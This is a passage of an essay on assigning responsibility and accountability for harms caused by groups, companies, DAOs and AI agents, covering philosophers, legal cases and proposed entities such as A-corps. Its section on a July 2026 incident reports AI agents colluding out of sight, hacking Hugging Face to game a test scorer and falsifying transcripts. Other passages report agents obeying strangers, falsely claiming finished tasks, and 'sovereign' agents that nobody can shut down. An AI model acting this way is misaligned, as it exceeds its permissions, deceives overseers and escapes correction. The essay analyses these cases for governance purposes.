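If nobody's fault matches the harm, we could stop asking about fault. Floridi (2016), in *Faultless responsibility*, examines harms that arise from actions that are harmless in themselves. Alice and Bob may intend different things, and their actions together may hurt someone although neither meant to. If we consider only intentions, we will find nobody responsible.

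Floridi's alternative borrows from the training of neural networks, in which an error in the output leads to adjustments back through the network. We identify the harm and then everyone who helped to cause it, whatever they intended. Each of them is fully responsible unless they can show that they played no part. They change how they act, and the process repeats until the results are acceptable. The scheme covers people, programs and mixed teams, as long as they can regulate their own actions, interact and learn.

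Two Dutch rulings show when a whole group is responsible for breaking a rule and when only one member is. Dutch traffic rules let two cyclists ride side by side, but not three. In 1948, the country's Supreme Court held all three riders responsible, not just the last to join, because each could easily have ended the violation. A similar rule let three boats moor side by side on a river. When a fourth tied up next to them, the court held in 1931 that only the fourth was responsible, since the others would have found it much harder to move.

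Floridi accepts that his scheme can be unfair to people who could not have prevented the harm. He replies that some responsibility is tragic in this way, and that people should know the rule in advance, as Dutch cyclists do. The aim is to prevent harm rather than to punish. He also sees a risk that reckless people will rely on the extra care of cautious ones, and that everyone will become too timid to try anything new.

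On the ferry, the default would make the assistant boatswain, the boatswain, the officers and the managers each fully responsible. That would have given them all a reason to ask about the doors, but it treats a man who overslept the same as managers who had refused a warning light. Much of what Floridi calls responsibility, though, is something like a duty to help put things right, not blame. The case of the boats suggests that a sensible way to divide that duty is to start with whoever could most easily have prevented the harm. Here that would be the managers, because a warning light is cheap.

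### Can the company or the machine be responsible?

Floridi leaves responsibility with the individuals in the network. List would also assign some to the organisation itself, if it meets three conditions:

- It can judge whether its choices are right or wrong, and respond to those judgements.
- It has the information it needs to make such judgements, or can reasonably get it.
- It controls which option it chooses.

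The ferry company plausibly met all of them. It had directors who could weigh safety against punctuality, captains who had suggested a safeguard, and enough money to install one. List says the law addressed only individual guilt and so missed the failure of the company as a whole.

Blaming the company needn't excuse its members. List thinks they answer for their parts in what the group does. They may carry out its actions, as the ship's officers did, or authorise them, as directors and owners do. They may also design the organisation, as whoever wrote the standing orders did.

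A company might try to avoid responsibility by making sure it had no means of considering right and wrong. List would therefore allow powerful organisations to operate in high-stakes settings only if they have procedures that satisfy his conditions. He proposes the same for AI systems, unless legal representatives take full responsibility for what a system does. He also supports an "ethical black box", a record like an aircraft's flight recorder that would let investigators reconstruct a system's decisions. Where none of this is realistic, he would use strict liability, as in the food industry. The owner or operator would pay for any harm, even after taking every precaution.

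List wrote in 2021 that AI systems did not yet meet the conditions for being held responsible, though he saw no reason in principle why electronic hardware should prevent them from doing so. He compares a system's designers to parents, who help shape their adult children but don't normally answer for what those children do. This comparison is too generous to developers because, unlike parents, they can test a system in thousands of situations before releasing it and can recall it afterwards.

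### Blame without feeling

Blaming a company or an AI system that feels nothing may seem pointless. Champagne compares autonomous robots to sociopaths. The robots may behave well most of the time, but he sees no real way to deter them from behaving badly, since they feel no pain.

A penalty can deter without causing pain. A fine can change what a company does because it sets budgets with profit in mind and its staff act on them, so we don't need to settle whether groups are conscious. A penalty could also deter an AI system that had a lasting goal the penalty could frustrate. But most AI agents have no money to lose and no clear aim beyond their current task. Their developer can retrain or withdraw them, but that is more like repairing a machine than punishing a wrongdoer.

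Retribution is harder to extend to companies and machines. If the point of punishment is to make wrongdoers suffer as they deserve, it can't work on something that doesn't suffer. The philosopher John Danaher calls the result a retribution gap, in which people want to punish somebody for what a machine did but have no suitable target. They may then pick an unsuitable one, such as the nearest employee. Fining a company has a similar problem, because shareholders and staff who did nothing wrong may end up paying.

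Blame can also be a demand. We tell someone they have done wrong and expect them to explain, apologise and change. Pettit calls something we can engage with in this way "conversable". A company can be conversable without feeling anything, provided that complaints reach people who can act on them. A chatbot can apologise, but if it keeps nothing from the conversation, the apology doesn't commit it to anything. For now, it makes sense to blame some companies, and to take complaints about AI systems to whoever can change those systems.

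### Decisions that nobody can change

Complaints don't always reach anyone who can act on them. In *The Unaccountability Machine* (2024), the economist Dan Davies calls arrangements where this happens "accountability sinks". For example, when an airline cancels a flight, a passenger complains to the employee at the gate, who has to follow a policy and can't make exceptions. Whoever wrote the policy never meets the passenger and may never hear about the complaint. Davies holds that people can be accountable for a decision only as far as they can change it, so shouting at the employee achieves nothing.

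The policy in this example works predictably, just as its author wrote it, unlike the learning machines that worried Matthias. Somebody usually creates a sink, sometimes to avoid complaints, so we can often blame the designer. But some sinks are useful. For example, an examiner who can't alter a mark after submitting it is harder to bribe. A sink becomes a problem when nobody can correct a mistake, and the usual remedy is to allow appeals to someone who can make exceptions.

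The real ferry company was only partly an accountability sink, because the captains' requests did reach managers who could have granted them. A company whose ferry doors were controlled by a learning system could more easily become one. The crew couldn't override the doors, the managers would defer to the system, and the maker would point out that the system had learned its behaviour in service. All of them might truthfully say that they could not have changed the decision on the day. List warns against letting people escape liability because "the algorithm did it". Giving the captain a switch on the bridge and a duty to check the doors would return the decision to a person.

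### A theorem about dividing responsibility

Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, claim to prove that in some groups of people and AI agents, nobody can divide the responsibility fairly. Their preprint, from April 2026, sets out four axioms for a fair division:

- **Attributability:** only those who made a difference to the outcome can have a share.
- **Foreseeability:** nobody's share can be larger than the probability that they could have given to the outcome, knowing what they knew and doing what they did.
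- **Non-vacuity:** at least one share is more than trivial.
- **Completeness:** the shares add up to 100%.

The theorem applies only if people and AI agents form a feedback loop, in which each one's output affects the next and the effects eventually return to the first. A doctor who reads a program's advice and then acts doesn't form a loop with it, but they do form one if the program adapts to the doctor's response and advises again before the decision is final.

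Each AI agent has an autonomy score between 0 and 1. Tibebu and Shemtaga calculate it by multiplying two numbers: how far the agent acts outside what its supervisor would approve, and how far it forms its beliefs independently of the supervisor. Λ is the lowest score among the AI agents in such loops. C_min is the smallest loop that contains at least one human and at least one AI agent, and |C_min| is the number of participants in it, counting both kinds. A fair division is impossible if

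Λ > 1 − 1/|C_min|

The proof uses an outcome that only the members of the smallest loop can affect, so only they can have a share of the responsibility for it. According to Tibebu and Shemtaga, no member can foresee the outcome with a probability above 1 − Λ, so no member's share can be larger than that. The shares therefore add up to at most |C_min| × (1 − Λ). If this total is less than 1, some of the responsibility is not assigned to anyone.

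For one person and one AI agent, |C_min| is 2 and the threshold is 1 − 1/2, or 0.5. If the agent scores 0.6, each of them can bear at most 40% of the responsibility, so 20% is left unassigned. For one person and two AI agents, the threshold is 1 − 1/3, or about 0.667. If both agents score 0.6, the three participants can together bear up to 120%, which is enough to assign all of the responsibility. If both score 0.7, the maximum falls to 90%.

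In the main medical example, a diagnostic program, a treatment program and a physician form a loop. The diagnostic program scores 0.30 × 0.85 = 0.255, and the treatment program scores 0.25 × 0.70 = 0.175. The lower score is far below the threshold of 0.667, so the theorem poses no problem for this hospital. A financial trading example comes closer, at 0.621. The scores in both examples are invented, and nobody has yet measured real ones in a working system.

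Tibebu and Shemtaga also simulated 3,000 random groups and found unassigned responsibility only in groups above the threshold. But their program calculated the unassigned share from the same formula, so the test could reveal little except programming errors. They say the test checks the model's internal consistency, not whether the model describes real systems.

The foreseeability axiom is the main weakness. Suppose an engineer skips a safety test, knowing that one untested boiler in ten explodes, and her boiler explodes. She could foresee the explosion with a probability of 10%, so the axiom limits her share of the responsibility to 10%. If nobody else contributed, the other 90% belongs to no one, even though the example involves no AI agent and no loop. Most people would think her fully responsible for risking other people's lives.

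Two steps in the proof also look doubtful. Tibebu and Shemtaga argue that because the agents are unpredictable, the outcome is hard to foresee. Yet a shopkeeper who leaves the door unlocked every night can foresee a theft without knowing which passer-by will commit it. The proof also excludes everyone outside the loop because, they say, outsiders can't change the rules by which its members respond. But an outsider whose instructions enter the loop can still change what the members do, and the company that runs the system may be such an outsider. The formula also implies, oddly, that adding participants to the smallest loop makes responsibility easier to assign, whereas Thompson's problem gets worse as more people are involved.

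Even if the proof is sound, the law can avoid its conclusion. Strict liability drops the foreseeability axiom, because the operator pays regardless of what it could foresee. Joint liability can let a victim recover the whole loss from any one of several wrongdoers, without anyone first having to find shares that add up to 100%. Tibebu and Shemtaga cite joint liability as a precedent for what they think we need above the threshold. They also accept that the impossibility disappears if we treat responsibility as collective, as Ubuntu ethics does. Accountability in Bovens's sense doesn't require shares, because a forum can question everyone in the loop, and the company outside it, before deciding how much blame each deserves.

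### Seven hundred agents and one company

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for their ability to exploit software flaws broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports the findings from six days at OpenAI's offices. Two of the three investigators work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and the third works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. OpenAI had meant the agents to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 took part in the attack.

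No person ordered the attack, and no single agent directed all of it. One agent gave out hundreds of assignments, but only about a tenth of all those made while it was active. Of 30 agents the investigators picked at random, 9 had received work that traced back to it. Many of the agents had tasks that OpenAI had unintentionally made impossible. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automatic scoring worked, so they could get a passing score anyway.

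According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, Hugging Face's investigators reconstructed about 17,600 actions from the break-in, attributed them to "an agent", and thought it was looking for the test's solutions. OpenAI's transcripts revealed how many agents there were and what they had written to one another. A forum that relied on Hugging Face's records alone would have had trouble counting the participants.

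The transcripts also bear on List's conditions. Wijk and colleagues report that the agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, but joined because they thought it would help their shared project and were inclined to help their peers. If the written reasoning is accurate, these agents could make a moral judgement, which is part of what List requires. They showed less sign of the capacity to respond to such a judgement, which he also requires. Of 533 agents active on the message board during the attack, over 90% soon joined in.

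We can know whom to question without deciding whether the agents were to blame. The causes were spread over hundreds of agents, but OpenAI chose the models, designed the testing environment and operated the whole system. In its account, published on 26 August, the company said several models were involved, primarily an internal research model running with reduced safeguards. According to IBTimes UK, OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and described stricter isolation, tighter limits on internet access and more monitoring.

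The outside investigators were a rather weak forum. They took no payment and saw over a thousand unredacted transcripts, but they worked by agreement with OpenAI, which could remove any non-public information from their report. They say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted otherwise. They didn't examine earlier incidents in training or OpenAI's plans for preventing another attack, and they had no power to impose consequences. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants fuller inquiries into such incidents, which could take weeks or months, to determine whether training had rewarded the behaviour and whether the developer's remedies would address the causes.

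Even a stronger forum would have to be careful with the evidence. Agents falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated, though only on a small scale. In the cases the investigators saw, the agents that discussed falsifying transcripts wanted to mislead the automatic scorer, not the investigators.

*Agents of Chaos*, a study from early 2026, found a similar weakness in agents' reports. Twenty researchers spent two weeks interacting with AI agents that had email accounts, lasting memory and the ability to run commands on a computer, and sometimes tried to make them misbehave. Some agents obeyed people who weren't their owners, and several reported finishing tasks they hadn't finished. If an agent damages its owner's files because a stranger asked it to, we might blame the stranger, the owner who left it open to strangers, the developer of the agent software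 or the company that trained the model. The study treats the question of who is responsible as an unsolved problem.

Official bodies can demand more than invited researchers can. *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Senator Josh Hawley gave OpenAI until 1 October to answer 16 questions. Hawley called it reckless to continue testing after OpenAI had detected the behaviour. *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (ABC News, 2026) describes separate demands for information by senators from both parties.

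On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI for creating a public nuisance and for unfair competition. According to IBTimes UK, his complaint alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 occasions when it lost control of agents, but had publicly reported only 27. He wants a court order requiring the company to end the nuisance, and a penalty of $2,500 from each defendant for every violation he can prove. By mid-November, no court had tested these allegations, and no official inquiry seems to have published findings.

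Bonta's case depends partly on what OpenAI could foresee. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'a yapay zeka modellerinin geliştirme sürecindeki güvenlik eksiklikleri nedeniyle dava açıldı* reports his argument that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI chose to run models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed test environment without enough supervision. If he is right, OpenAI could be held responsible even though nobody could have predicted which agent would find a way in.

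### Bovens's test applied to the four cases

The table applies the elements of Bovens's definition to a corporation, the spiral personas, Tornado Cash and the agents in the July incident.

| | Corporation | Spiral personas | Tornado Cash | AI agents in the July incident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who can give an account?** | The company, through its directors and staff | Users for their posts, AI companies for their models | The developers, for writing and releasing it | OpenAI, as the operator |
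| **To which forum?** | Courts, regulators and shareholders | Moderators for users, regulators for AI companies, none for the personas as a whole | A criminal court for the developers, none for the program | Senators and a California court |
| **Is there a duty to explain?** | Yes, in many matters | Hardly any for users, some for AI companies | A defendant must face trial but may stay silent | Yes in court, but OpenAI admitted the outside researchers voluntarily |
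| **Can the forum question and judge?** | Yes, if the records are good and the staff are honest | It can question a persona, but the answers commit nobody | It can read the code and judge the developers | It can question the company and read transcripts, some of them partly falsified |
| **What consequences are possible?** | Fines, compensation and loss of permission to operate | Removal of posts, and retraining or withdrawal of a model | Prison for a developer, while the program keeps running | Penalties and court orders for OpenAI, and retraining or shutdown for the agents |

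## How has the law treated bodies with no owner, office or author?

To hold a defendant to account, a court must be able to name it, notify it and take something from it. This was sometimes difficult long before software existed. A ship could do damage and sail home to an owner on another continent, and a harmful drug could have come from any of two hundred companies. Courts now apply the solutions developed for such cases to bodies that exist mostly as code, with mixed results.

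### Making a person or suing a thing

The most familiar solution is to make the body a legal person, which can own property, sign contracts, and sue and be sued in its own name. A legal person needs neither a mind nor an owner. Courts in India treat a Hindu idol as a legal person that can own temple land, and New Zealand's parliament gave the Whanganui River the same status in 2017. A manager acts for the idol, and two guardians act for the river, one chosen by the Crown and one by Māori tribes with interests in the river.

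A corporation also depends on human representatives. The state registers its name, its directors and officers answer for it, and its creditors can take its assets. If the officers disappear and the bank account is empty, a court can still rule against the company, but the winner will have trouble collecting.

When no suitable person will come to court, a plaintiff can sometimes sue a thing. A fuel supplier who hasn't been paid can sue the ship that burned the fuel. Court officers arrest the ship in port, and the owner must put up security and defend the claim or lose the ship to a sale. In 1844, the US Supreme Court upheld the forfeiture of the *Malek Adhel*, whose captain had attacked other vessels without the owners' knowledge. The owners got back only their cargo. Justice Joseph Story treated the ship as the offender because he thought there was often no other adequate way to stop such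 attacks.

When a ship loses a case, the pressure falls on its owners, which gives them a reason to choose their captains carefully. Suing a thing works only if officers can seize it and somebody wants it back.

### Partners and market shares

The law can also hold a body's participants responsible. In California, two or more people who carry on a business for profit as co-owners form a partnership, whether or not they intend to. Each general partner is normally liable for all of the partnership's debts. A plaintiff therefore needs to find only one partner who can pay, but has to show that this person was a partner.

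Sometimes the plaintiff knows the possible wrongdoers but can't tell which caused the harm. Judith Sindell's mother had taken DES, a synthetic hormone that doctors prescribed to prevent miscarriage, and Sindell later developed a tumour. About two hundred companies had made DES, and she couldn't find out whose pills her mother had taken. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the California Supreme Court let her sue a group of companies that together had a substantial share of the market. Each would pay in proportion to its share unless it proved it couldn't have made the pills her mother took.

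A company with 30% of the market would pay $300,000 of a $1 million award, even though it probably hadn't made the pills in that case. But if a thousand daughters with similar injuries sued, the company would pay about 30% of the total, roughly matching the harm its own pills caused. The method needs known suppliers, reliable sales figures and products that are equally dangerous. Courts have mostly refused to extend it. New York's highest court rejected it for handguns in 2001, partly because guns aren't interchangeable.

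Language models aren't interchangeable either. The mind virus experiments showed that they differ widely in how easily they go wrong. If an AI agent of unknown make damaged a company's files and then deleted its logs, dividing the cost among developers by market share would charge a careful developer at the same rate as a careless one.

### A summons in a chat box

A decentralised autonomous organisation, or DAO, is a body whose members vote with digital tokens on how to run its software and use its money. Ooki DAO controlled software on Ethereum that let people use borrowed money to bet on virtual currencies. A company, bZeroX, ran the software until August 2021, when it transferred control to the DAO. According to the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US regulator for such trading, bZeroX's founders believed the transfer would put the software beyond regulators' reach.

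The CFTC sued the DAO in September 2022. The DAO had no office to send the papers to, so the CFTC submitted the summons and complaint through the help chat box on the DAO's website and posted a notice in its discussion forum. In October 2022, Judge William Orrick accepted this as valid service. Several cryptocurrency industry groups then objected. As Proskauer's *From Code to Consequence* explains, Orrick had to decide whether the DAO could be sued at all before deciding whether the CFTC had served it properly. He held that the DAO was an unincorporated association, a category that has long covered clubs and other groups that never registered.

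Nobody appeared for the DAO, and in June 2023 Orrick ruled against it by default. The governing statute applies to any "person", which it defines to include associations. In his *Order Granting Motion for Default Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2023), he found that token holders controlled the software because they could vote to change its code, pause trading and direct payments. He imposed the statutory penalty of $214,514 for each of three violations, or $643,542 in all, and banned further violations.

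Orrick also ordered the website removed, which he thought might be the only way to give the ban any effect. The court reached the DAO partly through ordinary businesses with addresses. Ifrah Law's *CFTC Wins Suit Against DAO with Potential Broad Implications for DAO Ecosystem* notes that the order covered companies that hosted the site or registered its name, but didn't require anyone to shut down the software on the blockchain.

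The CFTC slightly overstated the decision's weight by calling it precedent-setting, in a statement quoted in Baker McKenzie's *Court Holds DAO May Be Sued as Person* (2023). In a default judgment, the judge assumes that the plaintiff's properly stated facts are true, and no other court has to follow a trial court's ruling. The industry groups did argue the legal question against the CFTC, but the DAO never defended itself and there seems to have been no appeal.

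### Which token holders are partners?

In the spring of 2023, Andrew Samuels bought about 132 tokens issued by Lido DAO, and he sold them at a loss in June. Lido pools its customers' cryptocurrency, uses it as the deposit that Ethereum requires from people who check transactions, and keeps 5% of the rewards. Samuels sued because Lido had not registered its tokens as securities. One of its founders lives in Cyprus, another lives on a remote Australian island territory, and the third's whereabouts are apparently unknown. So Samuels also sued four investment firms that held tokens, claiming that they were Lido's partners.

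In *Samuels v. Lido DAO* (2024), a company called Dolphin CL appeared to argue that Lido was only software and couldn't be sued. Judge Vince Chhabria rejected this argument. Samuels alleged that Lido had hired over 70 people, kept a treasury and made decisions by vote. Anyone could copy Lido's code, but Samuels was suing the people who ran one business with it.

The investment firms denied that this business was a partnership. They pointed out that a new partner normally needs the consent of all the others, whereas anyone can buy a token. Chhabria replied that partners can agree to different rules, and that the founders may have done so when they designed Lido to work through tokens that anyone could buy.

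Chhabria decided which firms might be partners by asking whether each had taken a meaningful part in running the DAO. Paradigm had bought 100 million tokens, a tenth of the total, and reportedly helped with research and code. Andreessen Horowitz had spent $70 million and announced that it would take part in governance. Dragonfly was a closer call, but it had used its votes to sell itself more tokens and said it looked forward to being more active. The complaint alleged little more about Robot Ventures than that it had bought some tokens and that Lido valued its expertise. Chhabria dismissed the claim against Robot Ventures and let the claims against the other three proceed.

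The judge decided only whether Samuels's allegations, if true, would support a claim. He left open whether the evidence would show a partnership of the founders alone or of everyone who held a token. According to the National Law Review's *Can Investors Themselves Be Liable For A Failure To Register* (2025), the court refused in February 2025 to certify the ruling for an early appeal. Patton Sullivan Brodehl's *The “DAO Jungle” Chronicles* reports that an earlier ruling against the DAO that became Ooki had also allowed a partnership claim to proceed.

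Chhabria's approach is fairer than making someone with ten dollars' worth of tokens liable for a business that stakes over $30 billion. But it gives large investors a reason to stay passive, since a firm that buys tokens and never votes is safer from liability than one that reads the proposals and objects to a bad one. A DAO can avoid some of this uncertainty by registering. Wyoming has let DAOs register as limited liability companies since 2021, which gives courts a name and an address and protects members from the DAO's debts.

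### Why the sanctions on Tornado Cash failed

Token holders could change how Ooki and Lido worked, but nobody could change the Tornado Cash contracts that mix deposits. The court in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* ruled against the sanctions for that reason.

The Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash in 2022 because North Korean hackers, among others, had used it to launder stolen money. The Treasury relied mainly on a 1977 law that lets the president block property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest. Six users sued, but in 2023 a district judge in Texas upheld the sanctions, holding that Tornado Cash was an association made up of its founders, its developers and a DAO, and that the smart contracts were its property.

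The Fifth Circuit reversed this in November 2024 because nobody could own the contracts or exclude others from using them. Over a thousand volunteers had taken part in the 2020 procedure that gave up control of the contracts, and the North Korean hackers could keep using them even under the sanctions.

The Treasury's rules counted contracts and services as property, so the court also considered whether the software was either of these. It held that a smart contract of this kind isn't a contract in the legal sense, because a contract needs at least two parties and there was nobody on the other side. It also held that the software wasn't a service, because it was a tool that performed a task without a person providing the effort. Having decided that the smart contracts weren't property, the court didn't need to decide whether Tornado Cash was an entity that could own anything. The judges recognised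 that the law didn't cover software like this, but said that only Congress could change that.

In March 2025, the Treasury took Tornado Cash off the sanctions list but kept Roman Semenov, one of its founders, on the list. The Treasury then argued that the case was over. The district judge disagreed, and in April he declared the original decision to sanction Tornado Cash unlawful and barred the Treasury from enforcing it.

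A sanction on property resembles the arrest of a ship. Taking the *Malek Adhel* put pressure on its owners because they wanted it back. The sanctions on the mixing contracts failed because nobody owned the contracts or could hand them over. Their main effect was to forbid Americans to use the contracts, which put the pressure on users, including some who only wanted privacy for lawful payments.

### Why a developer could still stand trial

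Roman Storm's conviction in August 2025 for running a business with the software is consistent with this result. The sanctions depended on whether anyone could own the contracts now, while the prosecution depended on what Storm had done and known over several years. He could be held responsible for that conduct even if nobody controlled the software any longer.

The prosecutors also argued that Storm and his co-founders ran a business around the unchangeable contracts, with a website that made them easy to use and a network of intermediaries who earned fees. Storm's lawyers replied that he never controlled the users' money. The trial judge, Katherine Polk Failla, had already ruled in 2024 that the offence of unlicensed money transmission doesn't require such control.

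A Dutch court went further in May 2024, when it sentenced another developer, Alexey Pertsev, to five years and four months in prison for money laundering. Pertsev argued that he couldn't have stopped criminals from using the software. The judges answered that he could have built in a way to stop them and chose not to. He has appealed.

On this reasoning, a developer can't escape responsibility for a system by making it impossible to control, because the developer chose to make it that way. That seems right when the developer knows who is already using the system and keeps promoting it. It's harder to justify for someone who publishes a privacy tool and has no further part in it. In August 2025, a senior US Justice Department official said that writing code without ill intent is not a crime, but prosecutors still have to decide what counts as ill intent.

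The arrangement also creates an unfortunate incentive. Tornado Cash's developers used their own names and could be found. Someone planning a similar system would learn from their case to stay anonymous, give up control early and leave nothing connected to the system, such as a website or a company, that a court could reach.

### Entities for groups of AI agents

The law generally treats AI agents as software that people or companies answer for. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) cites a Florida case in which a federal judge let claims proceed against a chatbot's developers after a teenager's suicide. According to *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026), Singapore's framework for AI agents, launched in January 2026, holds organisations legally accountable for what their agents do. *AI Identity* (2026) claims that no jurisdiction has established a liability framework for autonomous AI agents.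 That may be true of frameworks designed specifically for them, but a victim can still sue under the ordinary law of negligence or defective products.

Some writers would extend human liability. Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, considers AI agents that hire people through online job sites to carry out parts of a crime. The workers may not know what they are helping with, and the agent cannot legally have criminal intent. He proposes strict liability for users and workers where the risk is common knowledge, and separate offences for developers. He thinks punishing the agent itself would be impractical.

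Other writers want the law to recognise the group. Anna Beckers and Gunther Teubner's *Three Liability Regimes for Artificial Intelligence* (2021) proposes a rule for each of three situations. When a program acts for a person or company, that person or company would answer for it, much as an employer does for an employee. When people and a program work so closely together that nobody can separate their contributions, the law would treat them as a single enterprise. When many systems interact and nobody can trace the harm to any of them, a fund paid for by the industry would compensate the victim.

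Teubner works in Luhmann's tradition, and the second proposal reflects this by attaching responsibility to the association rather than to any one contributor's decision. Suppose a reporter and a writing program pass a draft back and forth until it contains a false accusation. The victim could claim against the enterprise without proving whether the reporter or the program introduced the accusation, and those behind the enterprise would pay. This is easy to apply to a newspaper but harder to apply to a spiral persona and its user, because the company that runs the model profits from the subscription but may know nothing about their project.

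Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) propose a new kind of company in *How to Count AIs*. They imagine a user in 2030 who lets an AI agent speed up their home internet connection. The agent makes seventeen copies of itself, which consult other companies' models and a group of small, cheap agents. Three months later, the FBI arrives because the home network has been using a defence contractor's connection without permission. The small agents no longer exist, and no one recognises the agent that approved the route. It is also unclear whether the original agent and its copies count as one agent or eighteen.

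Arbel and colleagues separate two legal problems. The first, which they call thin identity, is connecting each action by an AI agent to a human who can answer for it. The second, thick identity, is telling the agents apart so that a penalty affects the one that misbehaved. They think thick identity will matter more as people supervise their agents less.

Their solution is the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, which humans own and AI agents run. It could hold property, make contracts and go to court. Each A-corp would have a secure digital certificate, and only actions using it would legally count as the A-corp's. The owner would give the certificate to an AI manager, which could pass limited permissions to other agents. Anyone could then trace an authorised action to the owner.

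The case for thick identity depends on AI agents' need for resources. Whatever its goals, an AI agent needs computing power, which it would get through an A-corp. A manager that gave broad permissions to agents with different goals would risk losing those resources, so it would choose its subordinates carefully. A-corps with careless managers would run out of money and close. Arbel and colleagues expect the surviving A-corps to behave like single agents with consistent goals, and to obey the law when breaking it would cost them too much.

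*The Static Agent Assumption* objects that AI agents aren't persistent enough for this to work. The proposal partly answers this, since a company can keep the same goals while its staff changes, and an A-corp might too. But that takes time, and an A-corp could do a lot of damage before it failed.

According to Pearson's *Capitalizing Untethered AI Agents*, a financial penalty can work only on an AI agent that has a lasting identity, values money highly and has assets the legal system can threaten. An A-corp could supply the identity and hold the assets, but it couldn't make the agents inside it care about a fine that arrives after their task ends. The argument about resources also assumes that agents have to pay for computing power, when a sufficiently capable agent might steal it. Arbel and colleagues accept that voluntary registration won't be enough, so an A-corp law would need a way to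 deal with agents that don't register.

Delaware may try something similar on a small scale. *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, 2026) describes an "artificial intelligence company" managed day to day by an AI agent. Its single member, a person or an organisation, would have to keep it adequately funded. The company would have to log its activities and tell anyone it dealt with that it was part of a test. Officials could suspend it, and the programme would end after 30 months. Patibanda-Sanchez is Delaware's secretary of state and Nay runs Norm Ai, the company leading the project, so the article gives the sponsors' view.

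### AI agents that nobody can switch off

All these proposals assume that a court can reach the agent's owner, its assets or its machines. *Sovereign Agents* (Hu and Rong, 2026) considers agents for which this may not be true. Such an agent holds its own cryptocurrency and uses it to rent computers from many independent suppliers. It keeps its passwords and memory in a secure enclave, a part of a chip designed so that even the computer's owner can't see inside. Hu and Rong use "sovereign" to mean only that no single party can shut the agent down.

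Hu and Rong treat an AI agent's independence from human control as a matter of degree. Truth Terminal, an agent that attracted a $50,000 investment in Bitcoin, depended on a social media account that the platform could have suspended. Spore.fun's agents are closer to full independence. They issue tokens to pay for their computing and can create new agents, and according to Hu and Rong, even the people who launched them can't stop them or access their keys.

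Hu and Rong then look for someone to hold accountable at each layer of the technology. The cable company carries all traffic without examining it. The computers that maintain the blockchain have to process every valid transaction. Neither the computer's supplier nor the chip's manufacturer can see what is running in the enclave. The agent makes the decisions but isn't a legal person. Hu and Rong conclude that accountability "systematically evaporates" through the layers.

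This is convincing about the suppliers but less so about whoever launched the agent. The Dutch judges' answer to Pertsev would apply to that person too. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026) explains that people put agents on such systems mostly to earn money, and that the principal sets the objective, holds the owner's keys and collects the surplus. A court that found the principal would have an obvious defendant while the principal was alive.

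Hu and Rong's point about enforcement is stronger. Punishing the person who launched an agent may not stop it, just as convicting Storm didn't stop Tornado Cash. Making the agent a legal person wouldn't solve this either, because if only the agent can open its wallet, a court can order it to pay but can't collect the money. However, enclaves are less secure than their designers intend. In 2025, researchers demonstrated an attack called TEE.fail that let someone with physical access to a server extract secret keys from several widely used kinds of enclave.

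The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were far less independent than this. Hyperdimensional's *On the Loose* points out that they didn't copy themselves elsewhere or try to obtain other computers to run on. It predicts that truly sovereign agents will exist sooner or later, and that some will be hostile. Of the systems in these accounts, Spore.fun comes closest to being a sovereign agent.

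### A new person can be a shield

In 2022, Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told Jake Moffatt that he could fly first and claim a discount for bereaved passengers afterwards. When he took the airline to a tribunal in British Columbia, Air Canada suggested in effect that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal called this a remarkable submission and in 2024 ordered the airline to pay him about C$650. If the chatbot had been a legal person, the airline's argument might have worked, leaving Moffatt with a claim against a defendant that had no money.

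Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant warned in 2017 that people could use electronic persons in this way to escape liability. Timaite and Castelle (2025) similarly argue in *Agents Without Agency* that companies may have an incentive to use language that persuades the public their models are agents, because this can shift blame from the company to the model.

Businesses have long used ordinary companies like this. In *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966), a New York taxi owner had divided his fleet among ten companies, each with only one or two cabs and the minimum insurance. A pedestrian badly injured by one of the cabs tried to sue the owner personally. The state's highest court held that his complaint, as written, didn't justify ignoring the separate companies. Someone with a thousand AI agents could copy this arrangement cheaply by putting each agent in its own company with a few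 hundred dollars.

Supporters of the new entities have partial answers. Arbel and colleagues would let courts hold an A-corp's owners responsible when they could reasonably have prevented the harm. The A-corp would then be an additional defendant, and its owners would be no better protected from liability than before. *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI* (Brensing, 2026) also presents legal personhood as a practical instrument, and treating an agent as a person for one purpose need not excuse anyone else.

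The Delaware proposal protects owners more. It shields the member from the company's debts unless the member underfunds the company or uses it for fraud or a wilful violation of the law. Suppose the state requires $100,000 in capital, and the agent does $1 million of damage because the member never read its log. If the member met the capital requirement and broke no other law, the victims could bear $900,000 of the loss. Compulsory insurance could cover more of it, but an insurer would first have to estimate how much damage such an agent might do.

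## What would it take to oversee such a system, or to stop supporting it?

Liability and insurance deal with damage after it happens. Limiting damage beforehand requires someone to oversee the system while it runs. Oversight consists of four powers: to observe what a system is doing, question it or the people behind it, correct it, and stop it. Different people often hold these powers. For example, a night watchman who knows no chemistry can stop a chemical plant by pulling the main switch, but he can't correct the reaction that alarmed him, and the chemist who could may not be there.

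### Who holds the four powers?

Company law deliberately divides the powers to oversee, change and close a company. Auditors check the accounts, directors and regulators question the managers, the board can change a policy or dismiss the people who made it, and a court can wind the company up. Outsiders mostly see records prepared by the company's staff, so their oversight depends heavily on what the staff write down. The people who see a problem may also lack the power to correct it. On the ferry, captains saw the need for a warning light, but only the managers on shore could buy one.

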